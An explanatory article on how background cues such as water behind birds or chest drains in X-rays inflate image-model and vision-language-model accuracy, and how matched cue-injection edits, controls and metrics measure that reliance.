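# Background cues that inflate model accuracy, and how cue-injection tests detect reliance on them

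## How a helpful background raises a test score

A background cue is a part of an image or video, such as the scene behind an object, that suggests an answer to a question without being what the question asks about. For example, water behind a bird suggests a seabird, and a basketball court suggests that the people on it are playing basketball. Because such cues usually point to the right answer, a model that relies on them can score well on a test of recognising birds or actions while being rather poor at recognising either. A cue-injection test measures this reliance. The tester adds or swaps a cue, keeps the question, the correct answer and the evidence for it fixed, and records any change in the model's accuracy.

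Two kinds of model come up repeatedly in this field. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text, so one model can describe a photograph, count the chairs in it or name the weather. *HII-DPO* (2026) lists assistive technology, education, medical imaging and industrial inspection among the uses of vision-language models. Developers judge both kinds largely by accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test items with agreed answers.

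### One bird on three backgrounds

A test item shows a photograph of a gull and asks, "waterbird or landbird?" An editor cuts out the gull and pastes it, with its pixels unchanged, onto three backgrounds. The ocean is an aligned cue, because it suggests the correct answer. A bamboo forest is a contradicting cue, because it suggests a particular wrong answer, "landbird". Plain grey suggests neither answer, so it gives the neutral version of the item.

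Suppose one model classifies by the bird's bill, feet and plumage, while another classifies by the background and answers "waterbird" wherever there is water. Over the ocean, both are right. On grey, the bird-based model is right again, but the water-based model has to guess. With two possible answers, it will still be right about half the time, so a single neutral item is weak evidence of which cue a model uses. Only the contradicting version, the bamboo forest, is certain to separate them, because there the bird-based model answers "waterbird" and the water-based model answers "landbird".

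In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto seas, lakes or forests. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. A standard classifier averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images when each combination of bird and background was weighted by its share of the training set. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations was 60.0%.

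A rule that ignored the bird and used only the background would have scored 95% on the same weighting, so the average hardly distinguishes a good bird classifier from a water detector. The 60.0% is more informative because a pure water detector would have got every bird on the "wrong" background wrong. This classifier therefore did use the bird, but not enough to be reliable on unusual backgrounds. Real models tend to use both the object and its background, so it is useful to ask how much of the score comes from the background.

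### How training data tie things to places

Part of the correlation between objects and backgrounds exists in the real world. Cows graze on grass, gulls live near water, and people swim in pools. Another part comes from how people collect pictures. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives an example of each: waterbirds really do appear on water more often than landbirds do, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. Better collection can remove the signature, but an unbiased sample of gull photographs will still show a lot of water.

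Actions also tend to happen in particular places, so the background can help a model identify them. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) used image features from a network trained to recognise places to classify videos into 101 actions. This gave the right action 59.7% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. Backgrounds are similarly informative in still photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that models can classify objects fairly successfully from the background alone.

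Vision-language models seem to rely on an object's usual surroundings even though they learn from much broader material, mostly pictures and captions from the web. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images to text and supplies the image-processing part of many vision-language models. The study measured how often pairs of words appeared together in CLIP's training captions, after adjusting for each word's own frequency. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on images of the most unusual pairings than on images of the most usual ones. A similar pattern appeared in a vision-language model built on CLIP. An object that is common in the training data can therefore be harder for the model to identify because it is next to something unexpected.

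Training does little to discourage a model from relying on the background. It adjusts the model until its answers match the labels, and the label "cow" doesn't show which pixels are cow and which are grass. If grass is easier to detect and predicts the label nearly as well, the model may well learn to use grass.

Ordinary testing does not catch this reliance on the background. Developers usually shuffle one collection of images, train on most of it and hold back the rest as the test set. The held-back images are new to the model, but they come from the same source and contain the same link between background and label, in the same proportion. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in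 the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with that layout but did no better than chance once the positions changed. Shape, size or position alone would have been enough to solve the original test, so no score on it could have shown which one the network was using.

A high score on such a test is evidence that the model gets pictures of this kind right, but not of how it does so. Success on familiar scenes may come from the content of the image or merely from learned patterns of which objects usually appear together. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), one of the recent benchmarks motivated by this problem, uses deliberately odd scenes, such as a small wooden boat in a modern bathroom.

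### Cues, shortcuts and edits

A cue is any feature of the input that suggests an answer but is not what the question asks about. A cue may be reliable or unreliable.

In statistics, a "spurious correlation" is a link between two things where neither causes the other, often because some third thing causes both. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term more loosely, for a link between the correct answer and a feature that the task does not count as evidence for that answer. A spurious cue is that feature, such as the water behind a gull when the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics.

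A shortcut is a rule in the model that works well on the usual test data but fails when an incidental correlation breaks. A dataset may contain a strong spurious correlation that a given model doesn't use. For example, even if nearly every cow in a collection of photographs has grass behind it, it takes a further test to find out whether the model relies on the grass.

That test often relies on a counterfactual edit, which changes one thing in an image and leaves the rest alone, so that any change in the model's answer can be traced to the edit. For example, the instructions for an image generator in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) are to change only the one attribute or relation and preserve the background, lighting and camera angle.

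Some counterfactual edits change the fact being asked about, and therefore the correct answer. *CounterCount* (2026) tests counting with images that alter how many of some part a familiar subject has. Across 16 vision-language models, accuracy was 91.6% on images with the usual number and 49.5% on images with an altered number. Most of the wrong answers were the usual number, while human accuracy stayed near the maximum. On the ordinary images, then, identifying the subject was enough to get the count right. Cue-injection tests instead change the scenery and leave the gull as it is, so the correct answer stays the same.

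### Being affected by context and being wrong to use it

Discussions of background cues often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the background changes the model's answer, which an experimenter can settle by changing the background and counting how often the answer changes. The second is whether the model is wrong to use the background at all, which counting can't settle because it depends on the task and on what else the picture shows.

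The bird example already depends on an assumption of this sort about the task's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts* points out that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant evidence and the bird's own features would be spurious. The pictures and labels could be exactly the same for both purposes.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. In 287 papers they found four main grounds: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it fails to hold in new data, a person would not use it, or using it does harm. The most common was failure in new data, in 44% of the papers, and only 4% relied on a causal definition. These grounds can conflict. For example, water behind a gull is irrelevant if the question concerns the bird's anatomy, but it is a reliable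 cue for a camera that never leaves the coast, though not for one in a zoo. People use context too, so a person might well use the same cue. Whether using it does harm depends on what somebody does with the model's answer.

How much a background cue should count also depends on the quality of the other evidence in the image. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects errors that vision-language models make on everyday questions. In one example, a person holding an umbrella can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy even though sunlight is visible. The paper describes the correlations it studies as not necessarily irrelevant, just not generally reliable. That seems right for the umbrella. If the photograph shows no sky, shadows or wet ground, the umbrella may be the best evidence available, and "rainy" is a sensible guess. If sunlight is visible, it should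 outweigh the umbrella. Similarly, the sea is useful evidence that a distant speck is a gull, but it should count for very little in a sharp close-up.

If a model changes its answer when the background changes, the background affects its answer. This is a fault only if the rest of the picture contains enough evidence to answer correctly, or if the model will be used where the background misleads.

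### When the usual background is missing

Both points matter in chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients who are already being treated. Like the water behind the gull, the drain suggests the label but isn't part of what the label describes.

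*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that 80% of the positive test cases for a pneumothorax classifier had a drain. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The patients without drains most need the diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

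In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard classifier on X-rays in which drains and pneumothorax tended to occur together. Its AUROC was 0.995 on test images where both were present or both were absent. On images with only one of the two, it was 0.23, far worse than guessing, because the model tended to rank patients with a drain and no pneumothorax above patients with a pneumothorax and no drain. The test sets were small, but the gap was too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. When Kina and Petersen adjusted the model's scores separately for patients with and without drains, both figures became 0.73. The model had evidently learned some real signs of pneumothorax, but the drain had outweighed them, and much of the 0.995 had come from the drain. Kina and Petersen also found drain reliance in a classifier built on a large pretrained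 image model.

Whether a model should use a chest drain as evidence of pneumothorax depends on the task. The drain is excellent evidence for a researcher searching an archive for past cases, but it is useless to an emergency department trying to find untreated patients, because those patients do not have one.

Comparing patients with and without drains doesn't isolate the drain's effect, because the cases with drains may be easier to classify for other reasons, such as more accurate labels. A counterfactual edit avoids this problem by altering the cue within one patient's image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) used such edits to test ten classifiers for effusion, a build-up of fluid. The classifiers' training data differed in how strongly effusion was linked to the view from which the X-ray was taken. Changing only the view changed the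 effusion prediction in 11% of cases when the training data held no such link and in 47% when the link was strongest. Performance on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so a hospital could have learned little from ordinary test results about how much a classifier relied on the view.

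## Choosing the cue and making matched versions of each item

To test whether the background influences a model, a tester chooses a background feature and then makes versions of each item that differ in that feature and as little else as possible. Making the versions takes most of the work, because every way of editing a picture leaves traces that the model may also respond to.

### Ways of finding a cue

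The easiest way to find cues is to list the ones people already suspect. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) named three by hand for the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds: the background, words written on the image and a hint in the question. A radiologist could name the chest drain in the same way. However, this method misses any cue that nobody has thought of.

Counting which objects appear together in labelled photographs can turn up others. Raw counts are misleading, because people appear in so many photographs that they accompany almost everything. Mohammad and Younis instead used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two objects share a photograph with how often they would if they were unrelated:

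PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the proportion of photographs that contain x, and p(x, y) is the proportion that contain both x and y. If keyboards and computer mice each appeared in 2% of photographs, they would appear together in 0.04% by chance. If they actually appeared together in 1%, the ratio would be 25 and its logarithm well above zero. For each kind of object, Mohammad and Younis kept the five other kinds with the highest scores. When a photograph contains at least two of those five but not the object itself, the scene suggests an object that isn't there. For example, a test could ask "Is there a keyboard?" about a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no keyboard.

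This method finds only things that somebody has labelled, so it would miss a camera angle or a kind of lighting.

*From What to How* (2025) started from the model instead, flagging internal components of CLIP that contributed more than expected to confident predictions of a class. People then inspected what each component responded to. This exposed more than 220 failures. Some came from visual correlations, and others from text in the image or from ambiguous labels such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

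### How SpuriVerse turned errors into cues

A tester can also collect a model's mistakes and work back to their causes. Yang and colleagues built the SpuriVerse benchmark this way. They gave OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then asked GPT-4o whether a spurious correlation could explain each error and which features were responsible, which left 1,717 candidates. Human annotators accepted 194 of these and corrected the suspected feature where necessary. Strict review mattered because the prompt had stated that each error was "most likely due to spurious correlation", which encouraged GPT-4o to find one.

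To check the 194 candidates, Yang and colleagues had a language model write two short descriptions of a scene for each question. The correct answer was the same in both, but only one included the suspected feature. In the umbrella example, both scenes are sunny and one has an umbrella. An image generator made ten images from each description, and people checked that the images matched. The benchmark kept the 124 candidates for which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature than without it.

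This comparison is sensible, but ten images a side is a small sample. A model that was right 60% of the time with or without the feature would still show a drop of 30 points or more by chance about one time in eight, and each candidate had three chances to show such a drop because it was tested on three models. Some of the 124 may therefore be false alarms. Two members of the research team did the annotation, and the search began with one model's errors, so the collection may also miss cues that mislead other models. Not all 124 are background cues. About a third involve objects that usually go together, such as ski poles that lead a model to answer "skiing" when the person is walking. Another 37% involve whatever is most prominent in the picture.

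Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including the three they had used for selection. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, from 24% to 50% on the generated images with the misleading feature, and from 17% to 35% on the 124 original photographs. Chance accuracy was 41%. GPT-4o was bound to do badly on the original photographs because it had already got them wrong, but every other model also scored below chance on them. This suggests that many models give much the same wrong answers.

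Each model's accuracy was 33 to 52 points lower on the generated images than on the ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the misleading feature, but this gap probably overstates its effect. The ordinary questions are a separate random sample, whereas the generated images were made from questions that a strong model had answered incorrectly. The generated images without the feature would make a fairer comparison, but the main results omit them.

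Another experiment illustrates why a test needs aligned cues as well as contradicting ones. Yang and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the misleading generated images. Its accuracy on original photographs with cues it had not seen in training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that models need shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to avoid obvious answers because the obvious answer was wrong in every training image. A model with that habit would score well on a test made up entirely of contradicting cues, but would lose marks on items with aligned cues.

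### Ways of making the versions

The common methods of making aligned, contradicting and neutral versions differ mainly in how much of the original picture they preserve.

**Cut and paste.** The object's pixels stay the same, as in the gull example, but the object may not fit its new background. Light may fall on the gull from the left and on the forest from the right. The gull casts no shadow, and it may be too large for the trees or hang in mid-air. A rough cut also leaves a thin outline of the old background, so some of the sea may still surround the gull. If the new background already contains an object, that object has to be removed. Mohammad and Younis had to erase the original birds before they could swap backgrounds between Waterbirds images. In video, where some tests move an actor into a different scene, the cut has to be clean in every frame.

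**Inpainting** erases a region and fills the hole with plausible surroundings. It suits neutral versions because a tester can remove an umbrella and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. But shadows and reflections outside the erased region remain. When Mohammad and Younis erased objects from 100 photographs, an object detector still found the erased object in 20. A model that identifies the object in such a picture may be responding to its shadow rather than to the scene. Excluding those 20 photographs lowered the average measured reliance on the scene from 0.274 to 0.228, where zero means the scene causes no extra error, but it hardly changed the ranking of the 30 models.

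In **generative editing**, the tester describes the change in words and an image model redraws the picture. Edges, shadows and lighting usually fit better than in a pasted image, but the model may also change the object. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used the editor Emu2 to put objects from 33 classes into 20 backgrounds each for the COVAR dataset. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. The new backgrounds presumably caused much of that drop, but any damage Emu2 did to the objects could also have contributed, and the paper reports no human check of the edits.

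Image editors also learn from pictures in which gulls are near water, so they may be worse at producing unusual combinations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* discarded many of its attempts at unusual images. The paper considers this consistent with a bias toward familiar images, although some of the rejected images were ambiguous or of poor quality. The choice of editor may matter less. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) compared two editors and suggested that the choice makes little difference once they are competent enough.

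Generating both pictures from scratch, as Yang and colleagues did, gives less control than editing one. Two images of "a person in a sunny park" can differ in the person, the pose and the park, so the tester can learn very little about the umbrella's effect from a single pair. The tester needs many images per description to average these differences out.

3D rendering lets a tester keep the object, camera and lamps fixed and replace only the surroundings. The graphics software works out shadows and scale, so the object fits every background. But the tester needs a 3D model of everything in the scene, and the result may not look like a photograph. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) uses two rendered image sets, Movi-C and Movi-E, which place about 1,000 scanned objects on detailed backgrounds. Those objects are a small fraction of what a vision-language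 model might be shown. Studies of human vision have also used rendered household scenes to control the surroundings.

**Pasted text and marks.** Adding a word is the easiest edit to control, since the tester can keep the font, size and position fixed and change only the word. However, the added text can cover part of the evidence, and digital lettering often looks unlike anything in the scene. Photographing real objects with handwritten stickers avoids this mismatch. Mohammad and Younis note that LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model, could not read their pasted labels. A model like that appears resistant to misleading text only because it can't read it.

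### Checking that an edit is fair

An edited item is useful only if its correct answer is still correct after the edit. This seems easy to ensure when putting a gull on a new background, but it often fails when the edit changes something near the subject of the question. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used a generative editor to remove single objects from photographs, and asked three people to judge 60 of the resulting pairs without knowing how the models had answered. In 93.3% of their judgements, the editor had removed the right object. In 86.1%, the question still made sense and had an answer that a person could judge.

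Those figures are respectable for automatic editing, but whether they are good enough depends on the size of the effect under study. In one experiment from the same paper, removing an object changed 9.4% of a model's answers. If 14% of the items no longer have a clear answer, those items alone could account for a change of that size.

Unedited photographs need the same check. Mohammad and Younis audited questions on which nearly all their models' answers disagreed with the label. In one set, where most questions asked about objects that the scene suggested but that were labeled absent, they estimated that about 10% of the labels were wrong, partly because some of these objects were in the photographs.

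The evidence must also remain visible, and a tester can easily break this rule by accident by shrinking the object. When Agarwal and colleagues extended the scene around an African elephant so that the elephant became small, CLIP's prediction changed from "African elephant" to "freight car", apparently because of the railway track behind it. For one large version of CLIP, shrinking objects this way lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 32.6% and raised the proportion of errors driven by the background from 15.7% to 30.2%. A tester who compares a large gull on the sea with a small one in a forest therefore changes both the background and the gull's size, and the smaller size makes the background matter more.

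Software can catch some bad edits before people see them. *Counterfactual Tests* rejected an image if more than 20% of its pixels had changed, or if less than half of the changed area lay on the object meant to be removed. Only 35.5% of candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from another passed all the filters. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies a similar rule, requiring enough change inside the intended region and little outside it. These filters can't check whether a question still has the same answer. They may also favour small, isolated objects, so the surviving images may not be typical of the original collection.

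The most direct check is to have people answer the question for every version of the item, with plenty of time and without knowing which cue is being tested. If they can't agree on the correct answer, the item should be removed.

### Matched controls and placebo edits

Even a good edit can make a picture harder to recognise, so testers compare the misleading edit with a matched control, an edit of the same kind and size that does not mislead. If a model makes more errors after the misleading edit than after the control, the extra errors are unlikely to come from editing alone. The right control depends on the method.

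| Misleading edit | Matched control | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the object onto a background that suggests a wrong answer | Paste it onto another background that suggests the right one | Cut edges, missing shadows |
| Erase an object and ask whether it is there | Ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image | The filled region, and "no" as the correct answer |
| Have a generative editor change the cue | Have it redraw the picture with nothing changed | Redrawn texture and detail |
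| Paste a word that names a wrong answer | Paste a word that names the right one | Covered pixels, the presence of text |

The control in ImageNet-9, a set of edited photographs that Xiao and colleagues built, also pastes the object onto a different background of the same class. When the cue is a pasted word, a control word that names the right answer may help the model. The difference between the two versions then combines the harm from the misleading word with the help from the correct one. A version with an unrelated word of about the same length would separate the two effects.

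A placebo edit changes nothing relevant to the question, so it measures the effect of the editing tool alone. Mohammad and Younis made theirs by inpainting patches of background that held no labelled object. *Counterfactual Tests* used its generative editor to redraw 500 images while preserving their content. Redrawing changed 3.6% of one model's answers, while removing an object changed 9.4%. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%. Subtracting the placebo rate leaves an effect of about 6 percentage points for removing an object in both cases. Without the placebo, the step-by-step effect would have appeared to be 13.8 points, more than twice as large.

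Older, cruder edits also need placebos. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise to image regions that it had identified as spurious for a class. On one set of loggerhead turtle images, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1%. Strong reliance on the background could explain this drop, but so could the noise itself, which may never have appeared in the classifier's training data. Adding equal noise to a region that contains neither the turtle nor the cue would show how much of the drop the noise itself caused.

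A control can also apply to the whole image set. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* passed its ordinary examples through the same image model that had made the unusual ones. Both sets then had the same generated look, so a difference between them could not arise simply because one set was photographs and the other was generated.

### What happens without matched versions

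CounterAnimal, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is a well-known background test without matched versions. It contains photographs of 45 animal classes, with each class shown against common and uncommon backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) gives polar bears on grass as an example of the uncommon group. CLIP models did reasonably well on common backgrounds and much worse on uncommon ones, so Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP relies partly on the background.

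The conclusion is plausible, but *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) notes that the photographs are natural and unedited. The bear on the grass is therefore a different bear from the one on the snow, perhaps further away or facing the other way. Agarwal and colleagues also say the two groups were divided by CLIP's accuracy. If so, CLIP was bound to do worse on one of them, whatever caused its errors.

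To find the reason, Agarwal and colleagues hid groups of image patches from CLIP to see which ones had supported its answer, then checked whether those patches lay on the animal or on the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the images in the easier group and 46.6% in the harder one. The background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easier group and 7.3% in the harder one. These errors affected roughly 2.0% and 3.4% of all images in each group, so they explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. About 60% of the errors were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar that CLIP called a cheetah. The groups also differed in the animals' pose, viewpoint and size. For instance, the flamingos stood differently in the two groups.

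This method may underestimate the background's influence. If CLIP's prediction depends mainly on the animal, but two species of spotted cat score almost equally, the grass behind the cat might determine which one it predicts. The method would still attribute the error to the animal. However, Rubinstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by masking out the backgrounds altogether. For some models, a gap of about 6% or 10% between the two groups remained, which the hidden backgrounds can't explain. The drop on CounterAnimal is real, but it is a poor measure of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

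Uncontrolled features can also distort tests of gender bias. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues examined four gender bias benchmarks. In one kind of test, a model answers a question about a person in a photograph, such as "Is this person selfish?" The bias score is the difference between how often it answers "yes" for men and for women. But the men and women in these photographs tend to have different objects around them. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture could guess the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time.

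Hirota and colleagues then edited the surroundings and confirmed with human viewers that the person was still recognisable. They avoided generative editing because it could add its own biases. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed one model's bias score by an average of 20%. Slightly blurring the background changed the same model's score by 166% on one benchmark, but another model's by only 6%. Masking objects moved one model from least biased to second most biased. Changes to lighting, which is only weakly linked to gender in most of these benchmarks, usually moved the scores by less than 10%.

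The percentages exaggerate the changes because many of the original scores were small. A difference that grows from one percentage point to two counts as a 100% change. The lighting edits are only a rough control, since brightening a picture damages it less than covering parts of it with black patches. Blacking out patches of the same size that contain no labelled object would be a closer control. The study shows that these bias scores are fragile, and that a ranking of models by bias can depend on what else is in the photographs. It is weaker evidence for the stronger claim by Hirota and colleagues that the scores reflect the surroundings and not gender bias.

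### A checklist for matched versions

1. Before editing, write down the cue, the answer it suggests and the correct answer.
2. Make aligned, contradicting and neutral versions of every item, with the same question and the same object.
3. Keep the object's size, position and viewpoint the same, and look for leftover edges, shadows and reflections.
4. Have people who don't know the purpose of the test answer the question on each version, and drop items without a clear correct answer.
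5. Make a matched control edit for each misleading one, and report the errors on both.
6. Confirm that the model can detect the cue, for example by asking it to read a pasted word.
7. Report how many edits failed the checks, and why.

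## Measuring the change in accuracy

With three versions of every item, the tester runs the model on all of them and counts the correct answers. Call the accuracy A+ with aligned cues, A0 on neutral versions and A− with contradicting cues. Three differences follow:

gain = A+ − A0

loss = A0 − A−

swing = A+ − A− = gain + loss

In a hypothetical test of 200 items with four answer options each, a model gets 170 right with aligned cues, 140 on the neutral versions and 90 with contradicting cues, so its accuracies are 85%, 70% and 45%. The gain from aligned cues is 15 percentage points, the loss from contradicting cues is 25, and the swing between the two is 40.

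The gain measures how much the cue raises accuracy when it points to the right answer, and the loss measures how much it lowers accuracy when it points to a wrong one. The swing measures only how much accuracy depends on which way the cue points. It can be calculated without a neutral version, and the background gap that Xiao and colleagues report for ImageNet-9 is a difference of this sort. But the swing doesn't show whether the cue helped or hurt. A second model that scored 85% with helpful backgrounds, 85% with neutral ones and 45% with misleading ones would also have a swing of 40, although helpful backgrounds didn't raise its accuracy. So would a third that scored 85%, 45% and 45%, although misleading backgrounds didn't lower its accuracy.

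The split between gain and loss is only as reliable as the neutral version. If plain grey makes a gull harder to recognise than a natural background would, A0 is too low, which makes the gain too large and the loss too small but doesn't change the swing.

### How much a cue inflates an ordinary score

In a benchmark of ordinary photographs, most backgrounds may agree with the answer, a few contradict it and the rest favour no answer. Write s+ for the share of items with an aligned cue and s− for the share with a contradicting one. If the cue has the same average effect on these photographs as on the test versions, then

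ordinary accuracy = (s+ × A+) + (s− × A−) + (1 − s+ − s−) × A0

Inflation is the difference between this figure and A0, the accuracy the model would have if no background favoured any answer. Subtracting A0 and collecting terms gives

inflation = (s+ × gain) − (s− × loss)

When 80% of the items are aligned and 5% are contradicting, the first model's inflation is 0.80 × 15 − 0.05 × 25 = 10.75 points, so it scores 80.75% on the ordinary test instead of 70%. The other two models have the same swing but very different inflation.

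| Model | A+ | A0 | A− | Gain | Loss | Swing | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 70% | 45% | 15 | 25 | 40 | 10.75 |
| Second | 85% | 85% | 45% | 0 | 40 | 40 | −2 |
| Third | 85% | 45% | 45% | 40 | 0 | 40 | 32 |

Inflation depends on the benchmark as well as the model. On a benchmark with 50% aligned and 30% contradicting items, the first model's inflation would be zero, because 0.50 × 15 equals 0.30 × 25. The model would still use the background as much as before.

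Mohammad and Younis use similar arithmetic with two kinds of question, those where the cue agrees with the answer and those where it misleads. A model's error then rises linearly with the share of misleading questions. Their derivation assumes that each kind of question is as hard in the edited set as in the ordinary one, which could easily be false. For instance, if photographers get closer to gulls at sea than to gulls inland, the sea photographs are easier for reasons unrelated to the water.

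The shares also need estimating, and an imperfect detector overcounts rare cases. Suppose software detects 80% of contradicting backgrounds but wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the true share is 5%, the software will flag 8.75% of the items. Mohammad and Younis apply a standard correction, which subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share and divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Here, (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) gives the true share of 5%.

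### Reliance and targeted errors

Reliance uses the matched control edit to take out the part of the loss that comes from editing itself:

reliance = error with the contradicting cue − error under the matched control edit

Suppose the neutral versions in the invented test are unedited photographs, and the model gets 130 of 200 answers right after a control edit that favours no answer. Its error is 35% with the control edit and 55% with the contradicting cue, so its reliance on the cue is 20 points. The total loss in accuracy from the unedited photographs is 25 points, and the other 5 came from the editing itself.

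If the control named the right answer, the result would be closer to the difference in accuracy between right and wrong cues. Two published reliance figures are therefore comparable only if their controls are similar.

Mohammad and Younis average the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. This detects a shift from 10% to 45% even though the model's answer stays the same. Counting answers instead ranked their 30 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so testers can also measure reliance in models that return only text.

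A further check looks at which wrong answer the model gives:

targeted error rate = items on which the model gives the wrong answer that the cue suggests / all items

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure with marks on an image that suggest one of the answer options. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple but answered "red" when the marks suggested red. A model that answered "green" would also have been wrong, but it would not have followed the cue.

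In the invented test, the model makes 110 errors with contradicting cues. If 80 of these are the suggested answer, the targeted error rate is 40%. The model gives that answer on 20 of the neutral versions, or 10%, so the cue raises the rate by 30 points. This is more than the 25-point loss in accuracy because some answers moved from another wrong option to the suggested one. If the edit had only made the pictures harder to see, the 50 extra errors would probably have been spread across the three wrong options, with about 17 on the suggested one.

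With two options, every error is a targeted error, so counting targeted errors separately adds no information. The count is more useful in video, where a model that sees an actor moved into a new scene can wrongly name either the action the scene suggests or an unrelated one.

### Guessing, ceilings and floors

If a model uses only the background, it scores 100% with aligned cues and 0% with cues that contradict the correct answer. On neutral versions it has to guess. With two options it gets 50%, so its gain and loss are both 50 points. With four options the same model gets 25%, so its gain is 75 points and its loss is 25. Gains and losses from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not directly comparable.

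A standard correction estimates how many items a model actually knows by removing the lucky guesses. If k is the number of options,

share known = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, the formula lowers the first model's score from 70% to 60%, which corresponds to answering 120 items without guessing and guessing on the other 80, 20 of them correctly. The formula assumes that a model without an answer picks evenly among the options. This is plausible for the neutral versions but wrong for the contradicting ones, where the cue draws guesses toward one option and can push accuracy below chance. The below-chance scores on SpuriVerse may be an example of this.

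Neutral accuracy also limits how large the other measures can be. A model with 98% neutral accuracy can gain at most 2 points, so a small gain on an easy test is weak evidence that the model ignores the cue. Losses are limited too, to 30 points for a model that starts at 30%. Items of medium difficulty leave room for change in both directions. Comparisons of models with people can use log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.

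Limits of this kind also apply when cues are combined. Mohammad and Younis applied several cues at once to Waterbirds images and compared the drop in accuracy with the sum of the drops from each cue alone. The combined drop was more than 10 points smaller than the sum in 9 of the 25 comparisons, and more than 10 points larger in 2. The combined drop can be smaller because an error that either of two cues would cause alone is counted twice in the sum but only once when the cues are applied together.

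### Yes/no questions

Many tests ask whether something is in the picture, such as "Is there a keyboard?" A desk with a mouse and a monitor is an aligned cue if there is a keyboard and a contradicting cue if there isn't. Accuracy on such questions combines how well the model distinguishes present from absent objects with how readily it says "yes". Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates the two. It starts with the hit rate H, the share of "yes" answers when the object is present, and the false alarm rate F, the share of "yes" answers when it is absent:

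d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The sensitivity d′ is zero when the model answers "yes" equally often whether or not the object is there. The response bias c is zero when the model favors neither answer, negative when it favors "yes" and positive when it favors "no". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses these measures for questions about whether two photographs show the same animal, and equates a d′ of 1 with about 69% accuracy and a d′ of 2 with about 84%. This conversion holds when c is zero.

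Suppose a model detecting keyboards has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 40% in desk scenes, compared with 70% and 15% elsewhere. Its d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 in desk scenes and 0.52 + 1.04 = 1.56 elsewhere. Its response bias is −0.51 in desk scenes and +0.26 elsewhere. The desk made the model much more likely to answer "yes" but hardly changed its ability to tell whether a keyboard was there.

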